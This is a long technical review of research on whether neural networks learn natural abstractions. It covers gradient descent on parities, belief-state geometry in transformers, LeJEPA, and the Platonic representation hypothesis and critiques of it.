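Van Rooij's own remedy is to identify what makes a problem hard and check whether it stays small in real life. For example, calculating probabilities along a chain of ten-state variables is easy if each variable depends directly only on the one before it. If each depended on the previous 19, the same link-by-link method would need tables with 10²⁰ entries. The difficulty comes mainly from the number of direct dependencies, so a much longer chain would still be manageable if each variable had few of them.

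Researchers could look for natural abstractions in the same way, by asking which features of the world every efficient learner has to exploit, whatever its goals. One obvious candidate is that things interact mainly with their neighbours. Van Rooij also proposes testing people in the laboratory by making the feature that makes a task difficult large and seeing whether performance breaks down. To test the natural abstraction hypothesis, an experimenter would also have to check whether learners that succeed when the feature is small form the same summaries.

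## Does gradient descent find the right summary when we know what it is?

When researchers generate a network's training data, they know which hidden quantity the network should find and can check whether it does. A network could miss the quantity because even the best possible network wouldn't contain it, or because training never reaches the best network. Theorems about optimal predictors don't establish which network training produces.

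Gradient descent updates a model's parameters based only on how small changes to them would affect the error. It therefore finds a summary easily only if learning part of the summary already reduces the error.

### Why long parities give almost no signal

With a parity, learning part of the answer doesn't help. If a lamp shows the parity of switches 1, 3 and 4, someone who guesses switches 1, 3 and 5 will predict the lamp correctly half the time. Someone who guesses three wrong switches does equally well, so you can't tell from the error rate that the first guess is nearly right.

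*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) calculates how much signal remains. The network receives n random inputs, each +1 or −1, and has to output the product of k of them, which is their parity. The first example is a single artificial neuron that adds up all the inputs with equal weights. The average gradient for each input depends on how strongly a certain product of inputs correlates with the sign of the total. For an input in the parity, that product contains the other k − 1 members, while for any other input it contains all k members and the input itself. The shorter product correlates more strongly with the sign, so the relevant inputs have slightly larger gradients.

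That difference shrinks in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/2), and a learner needs roughly n^(k−1) examples to detect it. With 101 inputs, the exact formula gives these values:

| Inputs in the parity | Average gradient for a relevant input | Examples needed for the signal to match the sampling noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 300 |
| 4 | 0.0004 | 3 million |
| 6 | 0.00001 | 3 billion |
| 10 | 0.00000005 | 200 trillion |

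Gaussian elimination would need only about a hundred examples in every row if the data had no errors. With a constant rate of errors, the number of computing steps gradient descent needs on any architecture grows as n raised to a power proportional to k.

Gradient descent can still learn short parities. Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of network on parities of two to four inputs out of 10, 20 or 30. Every kind succeeded within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the attempts, given a suitable learning rate. The error typically stayed near chance for a long time and then fell suddenly, but the weights on the relevant inputs were already growing before it fell. The timing of the successes is also evidence against a random search, because none of a million runs of one task succeeded near the start, and a random search would have succeeded early in a few of them.

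### Targets that a network can learn in steps

A target that contains simpler targets is much cheaper to learn. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare two functions of the same four inputs, hidden among d inputs in total:

- the product z₁z₂z₃z₄
- the staircase z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄

A statistician would need about the same amount of data to identify the staircase or the product, but gradient descent learns the staircase far more easily. It learns z₁ first, because z₁ correlates with the target on its own. Once the network responds to z₁, the second term provides a clear signal about z₂, and the later inputs follow in the same way. With only the product, the network has to find all four inputs at once. If d is 100, the staircase takes on the order of 100 steps and the product on the order of a million, ignoring constants and logarithmic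 factors.

Abbe and colleagues define a function's leap as the largest number of inputs that a network has to discover at once if it learns the terms in the best order. The staircase has a leap of 1 and the product has a leap of 4. They conjecture that learning a function with leap L takes about d^(L−1) steps, or about d steps if L is 1, with a fresh example at each step.

In one experiment with 100 inputs, the target was a sum of four products, of the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 relevant inputs. Each product adds at most five new inputs, so the formula gives about 100⁴ steps, or a hundred million. For the product of 14 inputs alone, it gives about 100¹³, or 10²⁶. The error fell in stages, with a plateau before the network learned each new term.

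The conjecture covers only ordinary networks, because researchers can design unusual ones in which gradient descent imitates other algorithms. It also assumes that the number of relevant inputs stays fixed as d grows. Abbe and colleagues proved a version for two-layer networks with normally distributed inputs and a modified form of training.

A reader of Wentworth's 2025 research plan made a similar argument about learning in general. The plan recommends singular learning theory, which studies the geometry of the parameter settings that fit the data. The reader objected that the basic theory describes a learner that can try every setting, whereas gradient descent only explores near its current setting. On this view, learning time grows exponentially with the size of the largest piece of the solution that is useless until complete. If each extra parameter doubled the search time, a solution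 with 120 parameters would take about 10³⁶ steps to find all at once, but about three trillion if a network could learn it in three pieces of 40. The reader had not worked this out mathematically or tested it, though the leap conjecture has the same form.

This is encouraging for familiar abstractions. A network that can only tell hot gas from cold predicts better than one that can't, and each finer distinction improves its predictions a little more. But mediation and redundancy don't guarantee these gradual improvements, as in the hidden wiring example.

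### A theorem about the best solution

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, May 2026) proves that the best solution to one popular kind of training problem contains the world's hidden variables. LeJEPA trains an encoder, a network that turns an observation such as an image into a list of numbers. It trains on pairs of related observations, such as two frames of a video, and the encoder must give both members of a pair similar lists. Across all observations, the lists must also follow a standard normal distribution, which stops the encoder from giving every observation the same list.

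The theorem assumes that the world has n independent hidden variables, each normally distributed with a variance of 1. Between one observation and the next they drift according to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the two values. An unknown function, which may be highly nonlinear, turns the hidden variables into the observation. If the encoder also has n outputs, then its outputs at the optimum are exactly the hidden variables, up to a rotation or reflection.

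The proof compares how strongly different functions of a hidden variable correlate from one observation to the next. The correlation is ρ for a linear function, ρ² for a purely quadratic one and ρ³ for a purely cubic one. If ρ is 0.9, these are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Any curvature in the encoder's outputs therefore makes the paired lists less similar, so the best encoder is linear.

A near-optimal encoder approximately recovers the variables. For example, if ρ is 0.9, the outputs have exactly the required variances, and the similarity loss is 0.01 above its minimum, then the total squared error in the recovered variables averages at most 0.06. Klindt and colleagues proved that, among worlds with independent variables and additive noise, only the normal distribution allows this guarantee.

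The hidden variables are not an exact natural latent of the two observations. The first observation's variables mediate between them, but the second observation provides only a noisy estimate of those variables. The theorem is more useful for the question of how a mind will encode a summary, which natural latents leave open. Natural latents allow any relabelling, even encryption, whereas LeJEPA's optimum allows only rotations and reflections. A rotation can still mix speed with temperature, so the theorem doesn't separate a summary into individual concepts.

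It also doesn't show that training reaches the optimum, as Klindt and colleagues acknowledge. If the unknown function securely encrypted the hidden variables, the best possible encoder would still recover them, but no feasible training run would find that encoder.

Their experiments show that training can succeed in easier conditions. They scrambled up to 1,024 hidden variables with an invertible network and trained an encoder whose design allowed it to undo the scrambling. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in the hidden variables that a linear function of the encoder's outputs can explain. This encoder's R² stayed above 0.999. At the largest size, an encoder trained with another method, InfoNCE, reached only 0.72, lower than the roughly 0.76 for the scrambled data themselves.

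Images of a robot arm with two joints were a harder test. When the researchers drew the joint angles from the distribution the theorem assumes, R² reached 0.95. When they instead used consecutive frames from recordings of the arm carrying out a task under a trained controller, a linear formula recovered one joint's angle with an R² of 0.71 but could not recover the other's at all.

The recordings broke several assumptions, including that all hidden variables change at the same rate. Suppose one variable has a correlation of 0.99 between frames and another has 0.9. The square of the slow variable has a correlation of about 0.98, so it persists better than the fast variable. An encoder that only has to keep its outputs uncorrelated would do best by storing the slow variable and its square, so it would drop the fast variable even if training reached the optimum.

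These experiments tested decodability and whether the encoder's outputs were good enough for planning the arm's movements. They did not test mediation or redundancy.

### Networks that track hidden states

Hidden Markov models allow a more detailed test, because a researcher who built one can calculate what an ideal observer would believe after any sequence. The belief state is the probability of each hidden state, given everything observed so far. In the drawer with a heads-heavy and a tails-heavy coin, the probability that someone took the heads-heavy one starts at 50%. It rises to 90% after one head and returns to 50% after a head and a tail. If the hidden state can also change, the observer updates a row of probabilities η after seeing a symbol x by the rule

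η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1).

T⁽ˣ⁾ lists the probability of making each state transition while producing x, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Like a causal state, the belief state keeps everything the past reveals about the future, so it mediates between the past and the future.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol from such processes. One process, Mess3, has three hidden states, so every belief is a point in a triangle, and the possible beliefs form a fractal. A linear map from the network's 64 internal activations reproduced this fractal closely. When the researchers shuffled which belief went with which input, the same procedure produced only a blob in the middle of the triangle.

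Mess3 can't distinguish a network that represents the belief from one that represents only its next prediction, because an observer can calculate the belief from the probabilities of the next symbol alone. A second process repeatedly outputs two random bits followed by their XOR. Many of its 36 belief states give the same probabilities for the next bit. Distances between the network's representations of the beliefs matched the true distances with an R² of 0.95, but matched differences in the next prediction with an R² of only 0.31. So the network also represented distinctions that matter only for later predictions. The full pattern appeared when the researchers combined the activations from all layers, but not in any single layer.

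Another researcher had shown that perfect prediction didn't require this pattern, by hand-setting a transformer's weights so that it predicted the XOR process without representing the beliefs linearly. At least in a small case, this supports Wentworth's guess that something besides optimality favours recognisable summaries. An XOR of two bits is the shortest possible parity, so gradient descent's success here is consistent with longer parities being hard to learn.

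Longer training doesn't necessarily bring a network closer to the ideal summary. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2026) trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for 10 million steps each, and the error in their decoded beliefs fell roughly as a power law. In a single run of 100 million steps, the error later rose again and seemed to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network was converging on a nearby representation, because a finite transformer can't calculate the exact beliefs. The optimum available to a real network may therefore only approximate the true summary.

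### Splitting a summary into parts

An observer of several hidden processes running side by side could track them together or separately. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five processes, each with a three-dimensional hidden state, and assigned each combination of outputs an arbitrary number from 0 to 431. The numbering gave no indication that there were five processes. Representing a joint belief about all five takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while representing five separate beliefs takes only 5 × 2 = 10.

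The network's activity was spread over about 100 dimensions at the start of training. By the end, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation, and the five beliefs occupied nearly perpendicular directions. The main network was 120 dimensions wide, too narrow to hold the full joint belief, but a 480-dimension version with enough room for it gave similar results.

The researchers then replaced some of the symbols with random ones. The observer no longer knew whether a symbol was genuine, and that shared doubt linked the five beliefs, so separate beliefs became less accurate than a joint belief. Training still reached the simpler summary first, even when it was not the best one. At every noise level, the networks settled into about ten dimensions within a few hundred steps. When there was a lot of noise, they later expanded into more dimensions and improved their predictions.

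Gradient descent may therefore supply the division into separate concepts that natural latents lack. The division here depends on the processes being independent given the observed symbols. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the idea to two agents that respond to each other, and reports separate linear representations of the beliefs about each agent. Recurrent networks, an older design, showed the same tendency in the five-process experiment, but less clearly as they got larger.

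Each of the five beliefs corresponds exactly to a prediction about that process's next output. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the network remembered more about each process than it needed to predict that output, though it does show that the network separated the processes.

### Belief states in language models

Large language models can also track a process they first encounter in a prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. The open models' predictions improved quickly and levelled off after 5,000 to 10,000 letters. Late in the sequences, a linear formula recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and process.

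A high R² is limited evidence here, because these models have thousands of activations and the beliefs have only a few dimensions. For several processes, activations from sequences without the full hidden structure also gave surprisingly high values. The researchers therefore compared the results with what the next-letter probabilities alone could explain. For two of the four families of processes, the activations contained clearly more information about the beliefs than those probabilities could explain. For Mess3, the two explanations are equivalent, and for the remaining family, the results depended on the parameters.

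They also replaced a layer's entire activation at the last ten positions in the prompt with one calculated only from a chosen belief. In the later layers, this shifted the model's predictions to match the new belief, with accuracy close to that of the unmodified model. Inserting an unrelated belief didn't have this effect.

Of these experiments, the replacement comes closest to testing mediation inside a network. It discards everything at those positions except the belief, and the predictions remain good. The test is incomplete because later layers can still draw on unmodified positions earlier in the prompt, and the researchers checked only the next letter. They did not test redundancy, which would require working out the belief from later letters alone. As with causal states, that often isn't possible.

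The identity of the process is a better candidate for a natural latent. An observer can tell from any long stretch of the prompt which process produced it, and two such stretches, if widely separated, are nearly independent once the observer knows the process. A model has to infer roughly which process it is seeing before it can predict well, but the main experiments tested for beliefs about the current state.

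In addition, Balcells and colleagues chose the 40 processes for their distinctive belief patterns and because the models could predict them well. Their results therefore show what successful models contain, but not how often models succeed.

Ordinary text is even harder, because nobody knows the true hidden states. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched one layer of the language model Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose activity fills a triangle or a similar shape, as beliefs about a few hidden states would. In a small network with five known processes, the method recovered all five with an average R² of 0.61. In Gemma, it found 13 candidate groups.

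Unrelated features can also fill a triangle by accident, so Levinson tested whether a position in the triangle predicted the next word better than the best single feature did. Five of the 13 candidates passed in at least one of two sets of samples, and none of three random groups did. Only one of the five also responded to steering, which means pushing the model's activity towards a corner and checking whether the text changes as expected. Its corners seemed to correspond to first-, second- and third-person language. Its steering score was 0.42, compared with 0.36 for one random group, and its predictive advantage disappeared in the middle of the triangle, where a mixture of beliefs should matter most. This result is promising, but it is much weaker evidence than the experiments with known hidden states provide.

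### Good predictions without the expected law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated orbits, showing it only the positions of the planets and their sun at regular intervals. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it further, on a small set of examples, to predict gravitational forces. A network that already used forces should have learned this easily, but the transformer's predictions were poor. When the researchers looked for a formula that fitted those predictions, they got a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for each sample of solar systems.

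They also tested networks trained on the board game Othello, in which many sequences of moves can lead to the same board. The researchers gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network on a few labelled sequences, and recorded its answers for others. They repeated this with many sets of random labels. A network that generalises according to the board should give two sequences the same label each time if they lead to the same board, and often give them different labels if they don't. Instead, the network tended to give different boards the same label if they allowed the same next moves.

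Other researchers had already decoded the Othello board from the activations of networks trained on the game. The two results are compatible, because a network can contain information it doesn't use when it learns something new. Several descriptions of a game may be decodable at once, and decoding can't show which one the network relies on. Vafa and colleagues' method tests directly which one it relies on, but it doesn't test mediation or redundancy either.

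Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the orbit failure to the format of the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and represented each bin by an unrelated list of random numbers. The network had to learn from scratch that neighbouring bins are close together, and it did so only roughly. In simpler experiments with sine waves, Liu and colleagues found that the error in this learned map follows

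1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training positions. Going from 64 bins to 1,024 makes the error about 40 times as large, and the network needs about 25 times as much data to compensate.

They then gave the network plain coordinates and added noise to the past positions during training, so that it learned to tolerate its own small errors. A network given a long stretch of past positions now fitted an ellipse to the orbit, as Johannes Kepler did. One given only the most recent positions learned to represent the gravitational force, as in Isaac Newton's account. Under Newton's law, the last two positions are enough to predict the next one if they are close enough together in time.

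In the programme's terms, both networks may have found the natural latent. The law of gravity is the same in every example, so it has no entropy and isn't a latent. Two distant stretches of one orbit share the ellipse's size, shape and orientation, and the planet's timing. An astronomer can calculate these four numbers from the planet's position and velocity at any chosen moment, which are also four numbers, and vice versa. Kepler's description and Newton's are therefore the same natural latent expressed in different variables.

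The data came from the same kind of orbits, but the length of the network's memory determined which description it used. This is a practical problem for anyone who hopes to find familiar concepts inside a network. Someone looking for forces would find them in one network and not the other, even though the two descriptions are equivalent under the theorems.

### Several solutions to one task

Networks trained on the same task can learn different solutions even if only their random starting points differ. In 2023 Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda studied small networks trained to combine the elements of a group, a mathematical structure such as the set of all ways to shuffle five cards. Given two shuffles, the network has to output the result of doing one after the other. Mathematicians can represent these shuffles by matrices in several basic ways. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda concluded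 that the networks used these representations, but that different networks used different ones and learned them in a different order. Other researchers later disputed their account of how the networks worked.

Addition on a clock with 113 hours is a simpler example of the same kind of task. A network can solve it with waves of different frequencies, and there are 56 frequencies to choose from. If each network picked five at random, two networks would share fewer than one on average. Someone who compared their frequencies might conclude that the networks had nothing in common, even though both would give the same correct answer every time.

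The group-theory study went beyond decoding by examining how the networks calculated their answers, but it didn't test mediation or redundancy. The task also has no noise, so the inputs fully determine the right answer and a summary has no uncertainty to capture.

### What separates the successes from the failures

Training found the hidden quantity most reliably when the task kept requiring it and a rough version of it already helped. Belief states meet both conditions, since a slightly better belief gives slightly better predictions, and a network that discards a distinction between two beliefs will predict worse a few symbols later. Long parities fail the second condition because a rough version doesn't help. Gravitational force fails the first if the network can see enough of the past orbit to continue the ellipse without computing the force.

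The successes also involved only small processes. The 2024 experiments used processes with three to five hidden states, and the five-process experiment used parts of the same size. Shai, Marzen and colleagues expect that the beliefs needed for natural language have far more dimensions than a network does, so a language model would have to compress them. We don't yet know which parts it would keep, and the robot arm case shows that a training objective can favour the wrong ones.

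Some of the difference between the successes and failures comes from how the networks were tested. In most of the successes, a linear formula could decode the right quantity, whereas the clearest failures come from networks that had to use that quantity in a new task. The belief-state studies didn't test their networks on a new task, and those networks might have failed.

None of these studies measured redundancy inside a network, and most of the quantities they looked for wouldn't be exactly redundant even in the data. The four numbers that describe an orbit are an exception, because any stretch of a noiseless recording determines them. So Liu and colleagues' ellipse-fitting networks are probably the closest of these cases to a network that learned a known natural latent, and they learned it only after the researchers changed how the data represented space.

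## Does agreement between large models show that they have found natural abstractions?

Nobody knows the true hidden quantities behind photographs and ordinary text, so researchers can't check a large model's summaries against them, as they can in experiments with known latents. They can instead compare models with one another. If networks with different designs and training data represent the world in the same way, the convergence claim becomes more plausible. How much more depends on what the comparison measures and why the networks agree.

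### Comparing networks by their neighbours

A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, which is its representation of that input. Two networks' lists may have different lengths, and the order of the numbers is arbitrary, so researchers compare the relations between inputs instead. For each input, they find the k other inputs that each network represents most similarly. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average share of these neighbours that the two networks have in common:

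score = (1/n) Σᵢ |Aₖ(i) ∩ Bₖ(i)| / k,

where n is the number of inputs, and Aₖ(i) and Bₖ(i) are the two networks' sets of neighbours for input i.

Suppose a vision network sees photographs of five things, and a language network reads their names. To keep the example small, each network represents an input by a single number. The vision network puts the wolf at 0, the dog at 1, the cat at 4, the car at 10 and the lorry at 12. The language network puts the dog at 0, the cat at 1, the wolf at 3, the car at 10 and the lorry at 11. With k = 1, the neighbours are:

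| Input | Vision network | Language network | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Wolf | Cat | No |
| Wolf | Dog | Cat | No |
| Cat | Dog | Dog | Yes |
| Car | Lorry | Lorry | Yes |
| Lorry | Car | Car | Yes |

The score is 3/5, or 0.6. Unrelated networks would average k/(n − 1), or 0.25. Setting k = 2 raises this chance level to 0.5. It also raises the score to 0.8, because both networks group the animals together even though they order them differently. A larger k therefore tests for coarser agreement.

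Other measures use the distances themselves. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates the two networks' lists of distances between pairs of inputs. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares all the pairwise similarities and gives most weight to the directions in which the representations vary most.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that neural networks trained on different data and with different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things, and the shadows correspond to images and text.

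They first compared 78 vision models. Models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks gave images similar neighbours, while weak models differed more from one another. They then compared language models with vision models, using Wikipedia images and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours among the captions matched a vision model's neighbours among the images. But the score reached only 0.16, when chance would give about 0.01 and perfect agreement would give 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the rest of the gap is noise or a real difference.

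They suggest three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations suit many tasks than suit one, larger networks can get closer to the best representation, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. They also prove a result about an idealised world in which every event produces exactly one image and exactly one caption. Some networks learn by distinguishing observations that occur close together from random pairs. In the best such network, the similarity of observations a and b is, up to a constant,

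log [P(a,b) / (P(a)P(b))].

If two events occur together eight times as often as chance would predict, that association is 3 bits whether the network sees images or captions, so the optimal vision and language networks have the same similarities. Real captions leave out most of what an image shows, and Huh and colleagues accept that this could limit the agreement. Like the LeJEPA theorem, the result describes the optimal solution rather than what training reaches.

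### How much of the effect comes from the measure?

Some of the apparent convergence is a statistical artefact. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that scores such as CKA rise with the size of the networks even when the representations are unrelated. The widest representations in the study had about eight times as many dimensions as there were inputs, which makes chance correlations likely. Researchers also usually report only the best match among all pairs of layers, which for two 40-layer networks is the highest of 1,600 scores.

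They correct for this by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belong to the images, recomputing the best match, and repeating this many times. They then count as agreement only the amount by which the real score exceeds what shuffled data usually produce. With this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score across 204 pairs of models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which inputs are near one another, but not on the distances between them.

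*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that this agreement extends beyond close neighbours. The paper counted the links that two networks' minimum spanning trees have in common. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. In the animals and vehicles example, the trees share two of their four links, dog–cat and car–lorry. With real models, the proportion of shared links rose with model size, much as the neighbour score did. The paper then gave less weight to shared links whose lengths differed between the networks. A stricter requirement lowers any score, but this one also flattened the trend with model size, so larger models agree more about the links than about their lengths.

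Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Back into Plato's Cave*. They kept k at 10 and increased the collection from 1,024 image–caption pairs to 15 million. The score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, the nearest match to a photograph of a car may be any other car. In a large one, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. The score stayed stable when k was always 1% of the collection.

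*From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) correctly argues that the fall is at least partly an effect of scale, because a fixed k covers a smaller neighbourhood as the collection grows. But scale can't be the whole explanation, because pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the same enlarged collections. Image and text models therefore seem to share broad categories but organise the details differently. In a separate test with long captions, Koepke and colleagues found that the RSA score between vision and language models was only 51–58% of the score between vision models. Making the captions longer than about 250 words did not close the gap.

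They also found that recent language models no longer followed the original trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute much of this to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between scores on a general-knowledge test and agreement with a vision model was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 after a language model cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length. The highest agreement scores between a vision model and a language model were above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind.

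These results support the trend but not the stronger claim that models share a single representation. Herbst and colleagues also used 1,024 pairs and k = 10, so they measured the coarse agreement that Koepke and colleagues accept.

### Translating without a dictionary

Researchers can also test whether one model's representations can be translated into another's. A translator given enough matched examples could learn many arbitrary codes, so its success would be weak evidence that the models organise text alike. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set a harder task, with no matched examples. They gave the translator one model's embeddings (representations of whole passages) for a million passages, and the other model's embeddings for a different million.

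Without pairs, the translator has to rely on the overall shape of the two sets. Jha and colleagues trained it to produce embeddings that another network could not tell from real ones, to return to the starting point after translating there and back, and to preserve the relations between passages. They then tested whether the translation of a new passage was closer to the correct embedding than to any of the other candidates, of which there were about 8,000:

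| Test | Correct match |
|---|---|
| Questions and Wikipedia answers, models built on different base networks | 82–100% |
| Medical records, models built on different base networks | 1–60% |
| Questions and Wikipedia answers, to or from CLIP, which learned from images and text | 0–72% |

This is stronger evidence than a neighbour score. The programme's translation theorem guarantees only that a suitable function exists, but here gradient descent found one. In one case, accuracy was 81% with 50,000 embeddings from the first model, but only 1% with 10,000. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts.

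The results also show that a common origin matters a lot, since three of the models were built on BERT, an older language model, and their embeddings matched at least 99% of the time without translation. The weaker results for CLIP and medical records suggest that the shared structure is partly specific to the kind of data. Both models embed the same passage, so a good translation shows that they keep similar information about it, but not that this information is a natural latent.

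### Agreement among scientific models

Models of molecules and materials depend less on human descriptions than models of captions do. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models. Some read chemical formulas as text, and others received the positions of atoms or the sequences of proteins. The better a model predicted a material's energy, the more its representation resembled that of the best model. Models that read text also agreed with models that used atomic positions about small molecules, and their agreement scores were higher than the best published scores for vision and language models.

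Models sometimes agreed even when they performed badly. Weak models disagreed with one another on materials like those in their training data. But on larger molecules, unlike anything most of the models had trained on, nearly all of them did badly, yet their representations contained almost the same information. Edamadaka and colleagues concluded that the models had all fallen back on a representation that left out important chemistry. Someone who measured only their agreement could have wrongly concluded that they had discovered the same natural abstractions.

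The model MACE-OFF predicted the energies of small molecules well, but its representation agreed only weakly with those of the other good models. MACE-OFF did worse than one of those models on a broader set of molecules, so its representation may have suited only a narrow range of them.

### Do sparse autoencoders find the same features?

Two networks could have similar representations overall and still divide them into different concepts. Researchers often look for individual concepts with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. If those features are the concepts the network uses, repeating the procedure on the same network should find them again.

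Agreement between large models often doesn't show that they have found natural abstractions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same network and data, changing only the random starting weights. When the autoencoders had 131,000 features and were trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features recurred. Autoencoders with few features can be much more stable. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that five autoencoders with 15 features each, again differing only in their starting weights, matched 93.3% of their features on average.

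The network was the same each time, so the instability comes from the method. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that a second autoencoder may describe the same region of a network's activity using different directions. On data built from known low-dimensional features, the autoencoders recovered the right region but not the individual directions. Natural latents have a similar ambiguity, as in the example of the gear's speed and temperature.

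A further problem is that a network may represent a quantity such as temperature along a curve, which no single feature can follow because each feature is a straight direction. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a post by the AI interpretability company Goodfire, describes experiments that trained autoencoders on artificial mixtures of spheres, doughnuts and other shapes. Sometimes an autoencoder used a few features together as coordinates for a whole shape. At the other extreme, it used a separate feature for each point. In between, many features covered overlapping patches of the shape, which Goodfire calls dilution.

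The outcome depended on how many features the autoencoder could use at once. In the artificial data of *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), the paper behind the post, it worked best with about four. In real networks, Goodfire found dilution. For example, one feature responded to cold weather and another to extreme heat, at opposite ends of a single temperature curve. Two autoencoders could divide such a curve in different places and so seem to have found different concepts. Grouping features by how they fire together recovered some of the whole shapes.

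Unstable features are therefore weak evidence against convergence, but they make it harder to use a list of features to test whether two networks have the same concepts.

### One world, shared data or similar training?

Huh and colleagues argue that models agree because their data all describe the same world. But people also chose what to photograph, what to write about and which words to use. A photograph of a dog and its caption may produce similar representations because both reflect the same human categories. Models also share training data, and most of those compared here were trained by gradient descent. Many are transformers. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to imitate human abilities and that the available hardware favours some designs, both of which could make networks more alike.

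Philosophers have raised another objection to the Platonic interpretation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings agree across different kinds of data, but argues that representations can't be converging to a probability distribution over events, because such a distribution is not a representation. This objection seems to be mainly about wording, since networks could still converge on one way of encoding that distribution.

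*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a more serious difficulty, known as the disjunction problem. A network that responds the same way to dogs and to wolves at dusk might represent dogs and mistake the wolves for them, or it might represent "dogs or wolves at dusk". Correlations between networks can't settle which, because two networks could make the same mistake.

Researchers could separate the explanations by changing one factor at a time:

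| Comparison | If one world explains it | If human-made data explain it | If similar training explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very different designs and training methods, same data | Networks agree | Networks agree | Agreement falls |
| Same design, separate records of one world that people did not select or describe | Networks agree | Agreement falls | Networks agree |
| Same design, two simulated worlds with different regularities | Agreement falls | Agreement falls | Networks agree |

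The middle comparison is hard to carry out fully because people design the instruments. Researchers could at least avoid captions and vary the sensors, for example by training one network on echoes and another on infrared images.

The evidence suggests that all three explanations are partly right. In Edamadaka and colleagues' study, training data affected the representations of familiar materials more than architecture did, and architecture mattered more for unfamiliar molecules. But it is still plausible that the best models of familiar materials resemble one another because they model the same physical world.

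Animals provide a comparison that doesn't involve human-made data. Jenner and colleagues cite evidence that fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have neurons that respond to visual patterns at particular orientations, though these neurons form a pinwheel arrangement in only some species. The shared neurons suggest that some simple visual features come from the world, but they don't show whether different minds would share a concept like "dog".

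### What similarity doesn't show

A high neighbour score shows that two networks treat many of the same inputs as similar, for a given set of inputs and k. That is not enough to establish that either network has found a natural latent, which requires both redundancy and mediation.

Redundancy means that two different parts of the world contain the same information. When two vision models process the same photograph, or two text models process the same passage, their agreement can't show whether another part of the world contains that information too. Comparisons between images and captions come closer to testing redundancy, because an observer can often work out a broad category from either one. But the agreement score doesn't measure how uncertain the observer would still be, and the image's representation also contains details that the caption doesn't reveal, and vice versa.

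Agreement doesn't show mediation either. Two networks that recorded only "dog" or "car" could agree perfectly while missing the breed or colour, which a photograph and its caption also share. Two networks that stored complete copies of every photograph would also agree perfectly. A complete copy does mediate, but it fails redundancy because every pixel can't be recovered from the caption. Conversely, two networks could contain the same natural latent and agree no better than chance if one of them stored it in encrypted form.

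These comparisons also can't reveal summaries that no model has found. If images and captions share a quantity that every network misses, such as a securely encrypted bit, the omission doesn't lower the score.

### A direct test

A more direct approach would train networks to satisfy the conditions. A reader in an online discussion of natural abstractions proposed giving a network the variables X₁, …, Xₙ from a system that people already understand, and training it to produce a latent Λ that makes

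D(P(X₁,…,Xₙ|Λ) ‖ P(X₁|Λ) × … × P(Xₙ|Λ)) + a penalty for the information in Λ

as small as possible. The first term, averaged over the values of Λ, is zero when Λ mediates perfectly. Researchers would then compare the latents that different networks find, both with one another and with the quantities that scientists use. They could also train a second network to perform tasks using only Λ. If it did about as well as an ordinary network, Λ would contain what those tasks require.

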